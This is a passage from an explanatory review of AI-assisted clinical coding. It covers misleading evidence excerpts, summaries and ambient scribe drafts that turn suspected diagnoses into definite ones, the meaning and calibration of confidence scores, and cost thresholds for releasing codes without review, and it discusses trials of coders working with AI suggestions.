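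Past conditions cause errors like the one in the stroke case. A problem list might include "breast cancer" for a woman whose surgeon removed the tumour in 2017 and who has had no treatment since. The correct code is Z85.3 (personal history of breast cancer), but the highlighted words "breast cancer" fit the code for a current tumour equally well.

Copied text is harder to catch because a date on the excerpt may not help. Suppose a doctor copies "acute kidney injury, creatinine 2.4" from an August hospital note into an October office note and signs it. The excerpt shows the October date and the right doctor's name, but that day's creatinine is 1.0. If three more notes repeat the sentence, the software can display four matching passages, all from one observation in August. Software could compare the wording with earlier notes and show where the sentence first appeared.

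Some codes need evidence from more than one document. L89.153, for example, is the code for a stage 3 pressure ulcer over the sacrum, at the base of the spine. A nurse may record the stage, but the diagnosis must come from the doctor, so a reviewer who is shown a nursing entry of "sacral wound, stage 3" also needs to see the doctor's diagnosis. Beckh and colleagues suspect that missing links between such passages explain some of the odd evidence in MDACE, where a marked phrase makes sense only together with another one.

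A code with no excerpt is also harder to judge when evidence is spread across the record. When their annotators found no support for some codes in discharge summaries, Li and colleagues mostly blamed errors by the hospital's original coders. Support for some of those codes may have been in other documents, which the annotators didn't have.

Selective quotation can also mislead reviewers by leaving out evidence against the code. An admission note might read "pneumonia, start antibiotics", and a note two days later might read "infiltrate cleared with diuretics, pneumonia unlikely". A program that looks for the best supporting passage would quote the admission note accurately but leave out the doctor's later opinion.

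The wording of a language model's prompt can make this worse. Li and colleagues asked Gemini for passages "related to" a code, which could include evidence for or against it, and told it to leave out section names. A line from the family history or a sentence ruling out the disease could therefore appear in the same unlabelled list as evidence that supports the code.

The software shows no excerpt for a code it missed. If a stay should have 16 codes and the software suggests 12 of them with sound excerpts (a recall of 0.75), the reviewer can confirm all 12 and still submit an incomplete case. Better excerpts can't supply the missing codes, and they may make the list look more complete than it is. A network that scores every code can at least list those just below its cut-off. A language model that writes out only its chosen codes produces no such list, so the reviewer has to search the record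 for diagnoses that no suggestion covers.

### Summaries that turn doubt into fact

If the software reads an AI summary rather than the doctor's own note, the word that expressed doubt may be lost before coding begins. Du and colleagues built their benchmark, published in June 2026, to measure this. It contains 1,200 hospital documents with 9,184 mentions of conditions that the writer ruled out, suspected, left open or planned to investigate. Three language models from 2025 summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient. They did each task twice, once with a plain instruction and once with an instruction to preserve uncertain statements.

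The summaries for clinicians gave these results. The last two columns are shares of the conditions that the summary kept.

| Model | Instruction | Conditions kept | Same certainty | Rewritten as definite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Careful | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Careful | 62% | 63% | 24% |
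| gpt-oss-120b | Plain | 53% | 44% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Careful | 59% | 56% | 29% |

The models rarely made a condition sound less certain than the doctor had. With the plain instruction, they did this to about 2% of the conditions they kept. When rewriting for patients, they made 43–45% of the conditions they kept sound definite, a larger share than when summarising.

The careful instruction helped less than the last column suggests, because it also led the models to keep more conditions in their summaries. Of every 100 conditions in the original documents, Gemini's summaries presented about 19 as definite with the plain instruction and 15 with the careful one. The summaries written with the plain instruction dropped about half of the conditions. Leaving out a disease that the doctor ruled out may be sensible, but a suspected diagnosis missing from an inpatient summary can lead to a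 missed code.

The headline rate of two in five pools suspected diagnoses with conditions the doctor had ruled out, which made up about 35% of the mentions. It therefore doesn't show how often AI turns suspected diagnoses into firm ones. The researchers labelled the mentions by rule, and two reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. With the plain instruction, the reported outcomes don't account for 8–16% of the retained conditions. The direction of the errors is more certain than their exact frequency, because all three models showed it in both tasks.

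HCC Buddy's *AI summaries often drop a note's diagnostic hedges* (2026), an article on a trade site for coders, explains how dropped hedges affect coding. In an office visit, "possible pneumonia" should lead to a code for the cough, so a summary that omits "possible" leads to an unsupported code for pneumonia. For inpatients, the rule on uncertain diagnoses protects only those that the doctor still suspects at discharge, so it doesn't cover a suspicion in the admission note that the doctor later dropped. The benchmark contains no office notes, so the outpatient risk is an inference.

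In either setting, an excerpt from the summary would pass an exact-match check because the word "pneumonia" is in the summary, so the check has to run against the signed source note. HCC Buddy also warns against building a list of uncertain words from the outpatient rule alone. That rule names "probable" and "suspected" but covers "possible" and "likely" only under "other similar terms", so a list copied from it would miss two of the most common words.

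### When AI also drafted the note

Comparing the excerpt with the source note works only if the note is independent of AI. Many doctors now use ambient documentation tools, which listen to the visit and draft a note for the doctor to edit and sign. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "This could be pneumonia, so let's get an X-ray." The tool writes "pneumonia" without the "could be", and the doctor signs the note without noticing. The coding software then suggests pneumonia and quotes the signed note, which has the right author and date. An expert would pick the same passage, the model did use it, and the coding rules treat it as the doctor's own diagnosis. But the drafting tool turned a possibility into a diagnosis, so the coding software is in effect using one program's output to confirm another's.

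Such a draft would look the same as a note the doctor wrote, so researchers have studied what doctors change before they sign. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts and final notes for 62,811 note sections from University of California outpatient clinics. Where clinicians reworded the draft, they added hedging terms such as "likely" or "may" to 4,803 sections that had none, and removed all such terms from 3,135. HCC Buddy, in *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), takes this as a sign that the drafts were too definite.

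The counts are weak evidence for that reading, though it may be right. In the reworded text, hedging terms rose by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381. In the sections that contained any, the average length of that text rose by 55%, from 12.75 to 19.80 words, so the terms were no more frequent per word. The list also included "or" and "if", and it had 386 terms that add uncertainty but only 46 that add certainty, so almost any added text would tend to register as more doubtful.

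The individual substitutions are more convincing. The most common was "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times. They also changed "likely" to "possible" 20 times. The reverse changes weren't among the ten most frequent. Still, 91 edits are few for a data set of this size, and both "likely" and "possible" already rule out an outpatient code. Zhou and colleagues measured editing but didn't track how the notes were coded. As HCC Buddy points out, they also didn't count the overconfident drafts that doctors signed unchanged, which are the ones a coder would need to catch.

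If an AI tool drafted the visit note, a reviewer needs evidence that the tool didn't write to check it. For example, if the note lists pneumonia but the X-ray report shows no infiltrate, the reviewer has a reason to ask the doctor about the diagnosis. A recording of the visit could show that the doctor said only that it "could be" pneumonia, if the clinic keeps recordings and lets coders use them.

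## What does a confidence score mean, and when can it be trusted?

A reviewer can check an excerpt against the record but can't check a score of 0.93 that way, because a single code is either right or wrong. The score is meaningful only across many suggestions, and whether it can be trusted depends on how the software calculated it and whether today's cases resemble the ones the developer tested.

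### Where the number comes from

A classifier, such as the attention networks described earlier, calculates a raw score z for every code. The sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a model's raw score for a code into a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 2.6 becomes 0.93. Boguslav, Kiehl and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning foundational models to code diagnoses from veterinary health records*, used this method for 7,739 diagnosis codes and suggested every code that scored above 0.5. The converted score looks like a probability, but the formula does not guarantee that 93% of the codes that score 0.93 are right.

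A confidence score can also come from the probabilities a language model calculates as it writes. The model gives a probability to each token that could come next, so a developer can read off the probability of the tokens that make up the code. But a code such as N17.0 usually takes several tokens, and the first few may be nearly certain whichever kidney code the model chooses. *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that avoids this problem by using a multiple-choice question. ALIGN collects candidate codes for a drug name or a past illness, labels them A, B, C and so on, and adds "None of the above". The language model can answer only with a letter, and the probability of that letter becomes the code's score. The scores add up to 1 over the options, so a wrong code can score highly just because the other options are worse.

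*CPTCoder* (Wang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) scores procedure codes by having a language model produce several complete lists of codes for the same report. The system weights each list by its probability, and a code's score is the total weight of the lists that contain it. If three lists have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a code in the first and third lists scores 0.7. A code in all three scores 1.0, even if the code is wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank codes and decide what to review first, but warn against reading them as fully calibrated probabilities.

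The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works even with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. But the answer is itself generated text, and models use the scale differently. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared models on labelling qualitative research data. GPT-4o, an older model, never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent all its labels to a person. Claude Opus used more of the scale, and agreement was 54 percentage points higher for its high-confidence labels than for its low-confidence ones.

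A developer can also run the same note through the model ten times, with some randomness, and count how often each code appears. A code that appears in eight runs scores 0.8. This score measures consistency, so if the model misreads "history of stroke" as an acute stroke every time, the incorrect code I63.9 scores 1.0.

Finally, a second model can check the first one's work. In ALIGN, a separate language model compares each candidate with the official description of the code and removes those that don't fit. If the checker resembles the model it checks, both may make the same mistakes. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) used a different kind of checker for accounting software, a conventional statistical model trained on reviewers' past decisions to predict whether a reviewer would confirm each new suggestion.

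That checker predicts approval, so if bookkeepers routinely approve a certain mistake, it will learn to give that mistake a high score.

### Measuring calibration error

To measure calibration, a developer needs a set of suggestions with known answers. The developer sorts them into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share that were correct. Suppose a hospital checks 200 suggestions:

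| Suggestions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.95 | 126 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 0.65 | 33 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of suggestions in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of suggestions in band m and n is the total. In the example, the ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.065. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any band, which is 0.10 in the example.

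Both gaps could be partly due to chance. With only 60 suggestions in the lower band, an observed accuracy of 55% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 42% to 68%, which includes the stated 65%. Using ten narrow bands would make the estimates even less certain, because each band would contain fewer suggestions.

Scores can have a low ECE without being useful. In the example, 159 of the 200 suggestions (79.5%) were correct. If the software gave every suggestion a score of 0.795, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the reviewer decide which codes to question. The Brier score partly reflects whether scores are useful in this way. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct code counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If every suggestion in the example had its band's average confidence, the Brier score would be 0.142,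 compared with 0.163 if every score were 0.795. The example's scores do better despite their imperfect calibration because they separate safer suggestions from riskier ones.

Sinha and Pandey's results show the same distinction. They measured how often the accounting model's confidence was higher for a suggestion that a reviewer confirmed than for one that a reviewer corrected. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model's own confidence scored 0.662. Recalibration corrected the confidence scores but raised this result only to 0.672, whereas the separate checker reached 0.845. Most of the checker's gain probably came from the additional information it used, since recalibrating the original confidence barely improved the ranking. Sinha and Pandey instead credit the checker's better calibration.

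### Temperature scaling and the death certificates

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct confidence scores without retraining the model. The developer divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature T, before converting it to a probability. If T is 2, a raw score of 2.6 becomes 1.3, and the displayed confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.79. A temperature above 1 makes the scores less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The developer picks the temperature that makes the confidence scores best match the known answers on a set of cases.

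Temperature scaling keeps the codes in the same order and never moves a score across 0.5, so a system that suggests every code above 0.5 makes the same suggestions as before, with different scores. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), a study of road accident records, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.033 without changing any predictions. The model was still weak, finding only 38% of the most severe crashes both before and after scaling.

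A single temperature applies to every score, so it can't correct errors in opposite directions. If a model is overconfident about rare codes and underconfident about common ones, any change that improves the scores for one group will make the scores for the other worse.

Popescu and colleagues had a similar problem with their model for finding the underlying cause of death. Its average calibration was already good, with an ECE of 1.40 percentage points, and temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.13. But the MCE rose from 30.91 to 42.17 points. The model was right 99% of the time, so nearly all its predictions had a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, and the correction mainly suited that range. Calibration got worse in the low and middle bands, which contained few cases.

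Popescu and colleagues still consider the change worthwhile, because they care most about the high scores and would send the other cases to people anyway. This is reasonable for software that releases codes automatically, but the cases that reach a reviewer are the ones with the least reliable scores. In a band with an average confidence of 0.55, a gap of 42 points would mean that either 13% or 97% of the predictions were right. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because so few cases fell into these bands. A reviewer could reasonably treat such a score as a reason to look closely and ignore its exact value.

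The study is also limited as evidence about coding from notes, because the model never had to interpret phrases like "AKI, likely ATN" or an ambiguous problem list. For privacy reasons, the public data contain codes instead of the doctors' own words, so the researchers converted the codes back into their official titles and gave the model those.

### Rare codes

An average over thousands of suggestions can hide poor calibration for uncommon conditions. Suppose the 140 high-confidence suggestions in the earlier example consist of 100 common codes, 96 of them right, and 40 rare codes, 30 of them right. Overall accuracy is still 90%, but a displayed confidence of 0.95 corresponds to 96% accuracy for the common codes and 75% for the rare ones.

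Popescu and colleagues found that low confidence was a useful sign of error for one rare group of causes of death but not for another. Pregnancy and childbirth accounted for 215 certificates in the training and test data combined. The model was right in 58% of the cases it was tested on, and its typical confidence was only about 0.3. Diseases of the ear accounted for six certificates, and the model was wrong every time, with a confidence of 1. A reviewer who checked only low scores would have caught many of the pregnancy errors but none of the ear errors.

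Accuracy was generally very low for causes of death with fewer than 15 training examples. Software could therefore show how many training examples each code had, or send every code with fewer than some minimum number to a person, whatever its score. The number of examples is only a rough guide, since Boguslav and colleagues' best model perfectly predicted 398 codes that were rare in their data.

For many codes, nobody can measure calibration. Boguslav and colleagues set aside a tenth of their 246,473 veterinary visits for testing, and about half of the 7,739 codes never appeared in that tenth. The software can still display a score for those codes, but any evidence that the score is reliable comes from more common codes.

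### New hospitals

Scores can also lose their meaning when software moves to another hospital. *Automatic information extraction from childhood cancer pathology reports* describes a correction that makes it easy to see why. The method uses Bayes' theorem to work out how likely a prediction is to be right, given its score:

P(right | score) = P(score | right) × P(right) / [P(score | right) × P(right) + P(score | wrong) × P(wrong)]

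Suppose that 80% of suggestions at one hospital are right, and that 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones score above 0.9. Out of 1,000 suggestions, 480 right and 20 wrong ones score above 0.9, so a suggestion with a score that high has a 96% chance of being right. At a second hospital, the notes are harder and only 60% of suggestions are right. Even if the same percentages of right and wrong suggestions score above 0.9 there, that now means 360 right and 40 wrong ones out of 1,000, so the chance falls to 90%, although reviewers at both hospitals would see the same scores on the screen.

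The scores may also get worse at separating right codes from wrong ones. Popescu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the calibration of language models was up to 3.5 times worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Accuracy often falls too. CPTCoder's F1 score was 0.61 on test reports from its original source and 0.51 on 298 radiology reports from another hospital. Coding models from Taiwan also lost accuracy at a second hospital. Wang and colleagues didn't report how reliable the confidence scores remained, so a hospital that bought such a system would have to test them itself.

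A hospital can remedy this by checking the scores on local cases that the model wasn't trained on. The pathology study estimates its correction from separate validation data because a model usually does better on its own training cases. To estimate an accuracy of about 95% to within two percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 450 checked suggestions in that score band alone. It also needs to repeat the check when the software, the codes or the style of the notes changes.

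Some systems replace the single score with a set of possible codes. In conformal prediction, the developer takes past cases with known answers and finds the score that, say, 90% of the right codes reached. If that score is 0.08, the software shows every code that scores at least 0.08 for a new patient. One patient's set might contain only N17.0, while a less certain case might produce N17.0, N17.9 and two others. The method mathematically guarantees that the set will contain the right code at least 90% of the time.

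*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions how useful the guarantee is in a clinic. The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of past cases that the developer might have drawn. A hospital has only one such set, and if the draw was unlucky, the right code could be missing far more than 10% of the time. The basic guarantee is also an average over patients, so it could hold overall while failing for most people with a rare disease. Finally, it depends on new cases resembling the past ones, so it wouldn't automatically carry over to a second hospital.

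### Are language models overconfident?

Language models have a reputation for sounding sure when they are wrong. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, 2025) repeats one explanation, which is that developers train models to give the expected text the highest possible probability. This rewards confidence, and the models stay confident even when they are wrong.

Abumelha's own results are less one-sided. The task was to find particular symptoms and facts in notes that medical students had written for a licensing exam. After an extra round of training that penalised confident mistakes, the model's F1 score rose from 0.819 to 0.986, while its average confidence stayed at 0.84. The ECE worsened from 0.060 to 0.147 because the model had become much more accurate than its confidence scores implied, but the Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.036. A reviewer who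 looked only at the ECE would therefore think the better model was less trustworthy.

Confidence scores that are too low waste reviewers' time rather than letting errors through. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compared a language model's stated confidence with a separately calibrated score, in a project that sorted cancer patients' drugs into successive lines of treatment. The stated confidence gave little information about how many errors remained among unreviewed patients, and it led reviewers to check many cases that were already right. The calibrated score tracked the remaining errors closely. Where it was off, it slightly underestimated how often the model was right about patients with low scores.

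It is reasonable to assume that an untested language model is overconfident, but that assumption is a poor basis for correcting its scores. If the model is actually overcautious, a hospital that subtracted 10 points from every score would make the scores less accurate.

### A sure code and a complete list

A perfectly calibrated score for each code doesn't show whether the whole list is right. Suppose a hospital stay has ten suggested codes, each with a 95% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That figure doesn't account for codes the software missed.

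The best model that Boguslav and colleagues tested had a precision of 81.5% and a recall of 74.4%. It produced exactly the right list of codes for 52.2% of the visits. The veterinary records it coded were short, averaging 260 tokens, so lists for long hospital stays would probably contain more errors.

A classifier that scores every code could give the reviewer an estimate of how many correct codes it left out. If the scores are calibrated, the expected number is the sum of the scores below the cut-off. For example, if 40 unsuggested codes have an average score of 0.05, about two of them are probably correct. Few codes have good calibration at such low scores, so the estimate would be rough. The estimate also can't cover a condition that appears only in a document the software never read.

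### When does it pay to skip review?

A hospital that trusts its scores may want to release the highest-scoring codes without review. Whether this saves money depends on the chance that a code is right (p), the cost of a review (R), the cost of an error (E), and the share of errors that a review catches (c).

If the hospital releases a code without review, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If someone reviews it, the hospital pays for the review and for the errors that the reviewer misses, which comes to R + (1 − p) × (1 − c) × E. Skipping the review is therefore cheaper when

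(1 − p) × E × c < R

Suppose a review costs $3 and an error costs $60. If reviewers catch every error, the hospital should release a code without review only when the probability that it is correct is above 0.95. If they catch half, the threshold falls to 0.90.

A low catch rate can justify skipping review. At p = 0.92, releasing the code without review costs $4.80 on average. Reviewing it costs $5.40 in total if the review catches half of the errors, but only $3.00 if it catches all of them. A low catch rate is therefore at least as good a reason to improve the reviews as to drop them. The catch rate may also depend on the score itself, if people look less closely at codes with high scores.

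The formula works only if p is calibrated. In the earlier example, the software gave 140 suggestions an average confidence of 0.95, which is right at the break-even point for perfect reviewers. Their true accuracy was 90%, with 14 errors, so the costs look like this:

| | Release all 140 | Review, every error caught | Review, half caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | $0 | $420 | $420 |
| Remaining errors | $840 | $0 | $420 |
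| Total | $840 | $420 | $840 |

If reviewers caught every error, trusting the score would double the cost. If they caught only half, the true accuracy would equal the threshold, and the hospital would pay the same whether or not it trusted the score.

A single threshold for all codes is hard to defend because some errors cost much more than others. Suppose an error on a complex inpatient stay costs $40,000, the figure Gomez of UC Davis Health mentioned. If a thorough review costs $30 and catches every error, the hospital should release a code without review only if its confidence score is above 99.925%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate among released codes is below 0.075%, it would have to check about 4,000 of them and find no errors. Gomez's reluctance to automate these cases makes sense even if the software is very accurate.

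The formula also leaves out the missing codes that a reviewer may notice while checking a suggested one. If one review in 20 finds a missing code worth $60, that alone covers the $3 cost of each review. But a reviewer may also reject a correct code, which makes the review less valuable. And an error that the software repeats across thousands of claims can bring legal costs that aren't included in an average per code.

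### Thresholds and bands in real tests

Researchers have proposed automatic release for about a decade. *A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation* (Ning, Yu and Zhang, 2016) matched short diagnoses with ICD-10 code descriptions and used their similarity in meaning as the confidence score. With a threshold of 0.875, the system could release 79.44% of the diagnoses with an F1 of 97.43%, while the F1 for all diagnoses was 91.08%. Because the score measured similarity, 0.875 didn't mean an 87.5% chance that the code was right.

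A year later, *Automatic ICD-10 coding algorithm using an improved longest common subsequence* used a similar score with a threshold of 0.803. It released 82.4% of diagnoses, but their F1 was only 0.800. The paper calls this high accuracy and proposes releasing these codes without manual coding. If about a fifth of them were wrong, errors in the $60 example would cost an expected $12 per code, four times the cost of a review.

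Sending uncertain cases to people helps more when the score is better at identifying errors. ALIGN was right for about 73% of drug names, and holding back the least certain 30% raised its accuracy on the rest to about 90%, with the largest gains for uncommon drugs. The crash model gained much less. Withholding 144 of 718 records raised its average F1 across severity levels from 0.522 to 0.560 for the rest. In Sinha and Pandey's accounting data, reviewers could check 20% of transactions. Choosing them by the model's own confidence left 36.3% of the needed corrections unreviewed, and using the separate checker reduced this to 29.1%. Most of the remaining gap was due to the limit on reviews. Sinha and Pandey's figures imply that about 26% of transactions needed correcting, so even a perfect score would have left about 23% of the corrections unreviewed.

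Bands such as "high" and "medium" are easier to read than decimals, but a reviewer needs to know what error rate each one stands for. For software that codes patients' jobs, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health sets a goal of at most 10% errors at high confidence and 25% at medium. *Industry and Occupation in the Electronic Health Record* tested the software against codes that people had assigned. The software narrowly missed both goals for broad two-digit codes and missed them by a wide margin for detailed four-digit codes. Similarly, a medical coding system's "high confidence" label could be reliable for kidney failure in general (N17) but not for the specific type (N17.0).

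*The Use of EffectiveCAN with Confidence Levels for Automated ICD-10-CM/PCS Coding*, by Heirman, Lambrecht and colleagues, describes the closest test to a coder's daily work. They applied software from Solventum to 214 new same-day hospital stays with records in French. The software gave each stay, rather than each code, one of three confidence levels.

| Confidence | Share of stays | Precision | Recall | F1 |
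|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18% | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| Medium | 16% | 54% | 59% | 56% |
| Low | 65% | 75% | 54% | 63% |

Suggestions in the low band were more often right than those in the medium band. Heirman and colleagues attribute part of this to records with almost no text, for which the software had suggested a common code with moderate confidence. Without those records, the medium band's F1 was about 74%. The low band's recall was poor partly because the software withholds suggestions when it has low confidence in many of a stay's codes, so that coders don't have to correct a bad list. A low score is therefore more a sign that codes are missing than that the displayed codes are wrong. In the low band, three out of four displayed codes were right, but coders had to find nearly half of the codes without help.

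Heirman and colleagues conclude that the high band could go through with little or no human review, but about 39 stays is weak evidence for that conclusion. The coders who set the reference codes had also seen the software's suggestions first, so any wrong suggestion they accepted counted as correct. Even if the 92% precision is accurate, it falls below the 0.95 threshold for perfect reviewers in the $60 example, though it is above the 0.90 threshold for reviewers who catch half of the errors.

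Solventum keeps its method for setting the cutoffs between bands secret, so outsiders can't judge it. The software can also adjust its confidence levels in response to what coders do with its suggestions. Heirman and colleagues didn't test this feature on the French records, but they report that after about a year of use on Dutch records, 50% of cases were in the high band and 25% in the medium band, with a combined F1 above 90%. The improvement could come from better predictions or from coders growing used to accepting the software's suggestions, since each acceptance would count as evidence that the software was right.

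Automatic release makes such drift harder to detect, because nobody looks at the codes above the threshold. A hospital could keep having coders check a random sample of released cases by assigning codes from the full record before they see the software's list. Suppose it releases 10,000 codes a month with an average confidence of 0.97. If the scores are calibrated, about 300 of those codes are wrong, and a random sample of 500 should contain about 15 errors. If the coders find 40, the scores are too high, and the hospital should raise the threshold or go back to reviewing every code until it knows why.

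## How often do reviewers accept wrong suggestions?

Whether a hospital can safely skip review depends partly on how many errors its reviewers would catch. The cost examples assumed that reviewers catch either all errors or half of them. The real share is still unknown for medical coders. Three trials published between 2024 and 2026 measured coders' speed and accuracy with AI suggestions, but none reports how often coders accepted a wrong one. Studies of doctors have measured something closer, the error rate after wrong advice. It ranges from a few percent to about 80%, partly because the studies count different things.

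### Bias, anchoring and reasonable trust

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong suggestion, such as the acute stroke code I63.9 for the woman whose stroke was in 2019. An error of omission is missing a condition because the software never suggested it.

An accepted error doesn't always indicate bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines errors of commission as following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. A coder who doesn't know the rule on past strokes might have chosen I63.9 without any software, so the suggestion may not have caused the mistake.

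Anchoring is the influence of the first piece of information on a later judgement. It can affect reviewers even when they reject a suggestion. A coder who sees N17.0 might decide that the record doesn't support tubular necrosis and change the code to N17.9, unspecified kidney failure, without checking whether the patient had kidney failure at all.

It can also be reasonable to trust software that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the software gets 97% of blood pressure codes right, and a coder working alone gets 94% right. A coder who follows the software when in doubt will accept some wrong codes but may make fewer errors overall. To identify harmful over-reliance, researchers need to know what the same coder would have done without the suggestion.

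### Planting errors, or asking twice

Researchers can measure how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions by planting some. For example, one group of coders could review 100 notes, each with a planted wrong code, while another group codes the same notes without suggestions. If the first group accepts 30 of the planted codes and the second group makes the same mistake in 12 notes, the suggestions account for about 18 of the 30 errors. To measure omissions, the researchers could remove a correct code from the suggestions and count how often coders add it back.

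The other way is to ask the same person twice, once without the advice and once with it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, call a change from right to wrong after bad advice a negative consultation. A change from wrong to right after good advice is a positive one. If the answer is a number, researchers can also calculate how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

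If a doctor first estimates 20%, the software suggests 40% and the doctor settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. Medical codes can't be averaged like percentages, so a coding study would have to count changes from one code to another.

Both methods can distort the result. Planted errors may be more frequent or more obvious than real ones. Asking people for an answer just before showing them the advice makes them think independently, which automation bias would otherwise keep them from doing. Researchers can leave a few weeks between the two answers, but people sometimes change their minds in that time for reasons unrelated to the software.

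### Easy-ICD: faster on long notes

Easy-ICD is a Norwegian tool that suggests codes for digestive diseases. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool with nurses, doctors and coding experts from Norway and Sweden. The analysis covers 15 participants, who each coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries, ten long and ten short. Each person used the tool for either the long summaries or the short ones and coded the rest without it.

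With the tool on, the screen showed the note and five to seven suggested codes. Participants could select one or more or look up a different code. The trial's protocol, Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues (2024), *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding*, also lists colour-coded highlighting to explain the suggestions. Neither description of the screen includes a confidence score.

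| Notes | Median time without tool | Median time with tool | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (average 307 words) | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | 62% | 67% |
| Short (average 166 words) | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds | 60% | 70% |

In the trial, the tool saved an estimated 123 seconds on long notes, or 46%. On short notes, people using the tool were slightly slower, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The accuracy gains weren't statistically significant either. For short notes, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of about 25.

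Language may explain part of the time saving on the long notes. All the notes were in Swedish, and six of the nine people who coded the long ones without the tool were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who had the tool. Many Norwegians read Swedish well, but probably not as fast as Swedes do. The groups swapped for the short notes, so the same imbalance could have hidden a time saving there.

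The protocol included a plan to examine how often coders adopted wrong suggestions and how those suggestions affected their performance. The software logged whether participants accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion, so the trial collected much of the necessary data. But the published results contain only the main comparisons and the participants' ratings of the tool.

Even if that analysis existed, it might not apply to other screens. A list of five to seven codes for a short note usually contains more wrong codes than right ones, so coders expect to reject most of it. A screen that fills in one code for reviewers to confirm creates a different expectation, and they might accept wrong codes more readily.

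### The Taiwanese trial: ten specialists in a working hospital

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI suggestions during routine work at a medical centre in Kaohsiung. For 13 weeks in late 2024, ten certified coding specialists rotated between manual coding and three AI models. HAN highlighted the key terms for its predicted codes. The other two, PubMedGPT-2 and BioMistral, are language models trained on biomedical text. The specialists knew when they had AI support but not which model they were using.

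Across 10,688 discharge summaries, the specialists coded faster with each of the three models than by hand. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and HAN. The models' ranking by accuracy was different. The table also includes BERT, an older kind of language model that Dai and colleagues tested on the records but didn't give to the specialists.

| Model | Precision at the trial hospital | Recall at the trial hospital | Precision at a second hospital |
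|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 34% | 17% | 30% |
| PubMedGPT-2 | 70% | 42% | 37% |
| BioMistral | 78% | 73% | 67% |
| BERT | 88% | 28% | 14% |

Specialists saved time with PubMedGPT-2 even though it missed more than half of the codes, which should have made its lists take longer to complete than BioMistral's. This may be because its lists were shorter, or because the specialists didn't search for all the missing codes. Only the first explanation is consistent with a thorough review, and the trial's results don't show which is correct.

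Dai and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not fall, but their accuracy tables evaluate the models and don't compare the specialists' work with and without AI. The reference codes also appear to come from the specialists themselves. If so, a wrong suggestion that a specialist accepted would count as correct.

The time savings are uncertain too. The share of summaries coded with AI rose from 37% in October to 91% in December, which means much of the manual coding took place early in the trial. Changes in workload or growing familiarity with the system could therefore account for part of the difference in coding time.

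The specialists were less satisfied with HAN than with BioMistral, but HAN was also the least accurate model they used. Two out of three of its suggested codes were wrong, and highlighted terms are little help at that error rate. The lower satisfaction therefore doesn't show that the specialists disliked highlighting.

Accepting suggestions out of habit can be risky because a model's precision may fall at a new hospital. When Dai and colleagues ran the models on the second hospital's past records without retraining them, BERT's precision fell from 88% to 14%. No coders worked with the suggestions there, but a coder who had learned to accept nearly everything at the first hospital would have been accepting mostly wrong codes.

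### CliniCoCo: experts and interns

CliniCoCo, a Chinese system, shows coders a heatmap of the words that influenced a prediction, along with similar past cases, and lets them set the confidence threshold above which it suggests codes. In *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave ten records to nine coders from a hospital in Jiangsu. Some coders used the full system, some saw only its predictions, and some worked by hand. The coders also had three levels of experience, so there was on average only one coder for each combination of working method and experience level.

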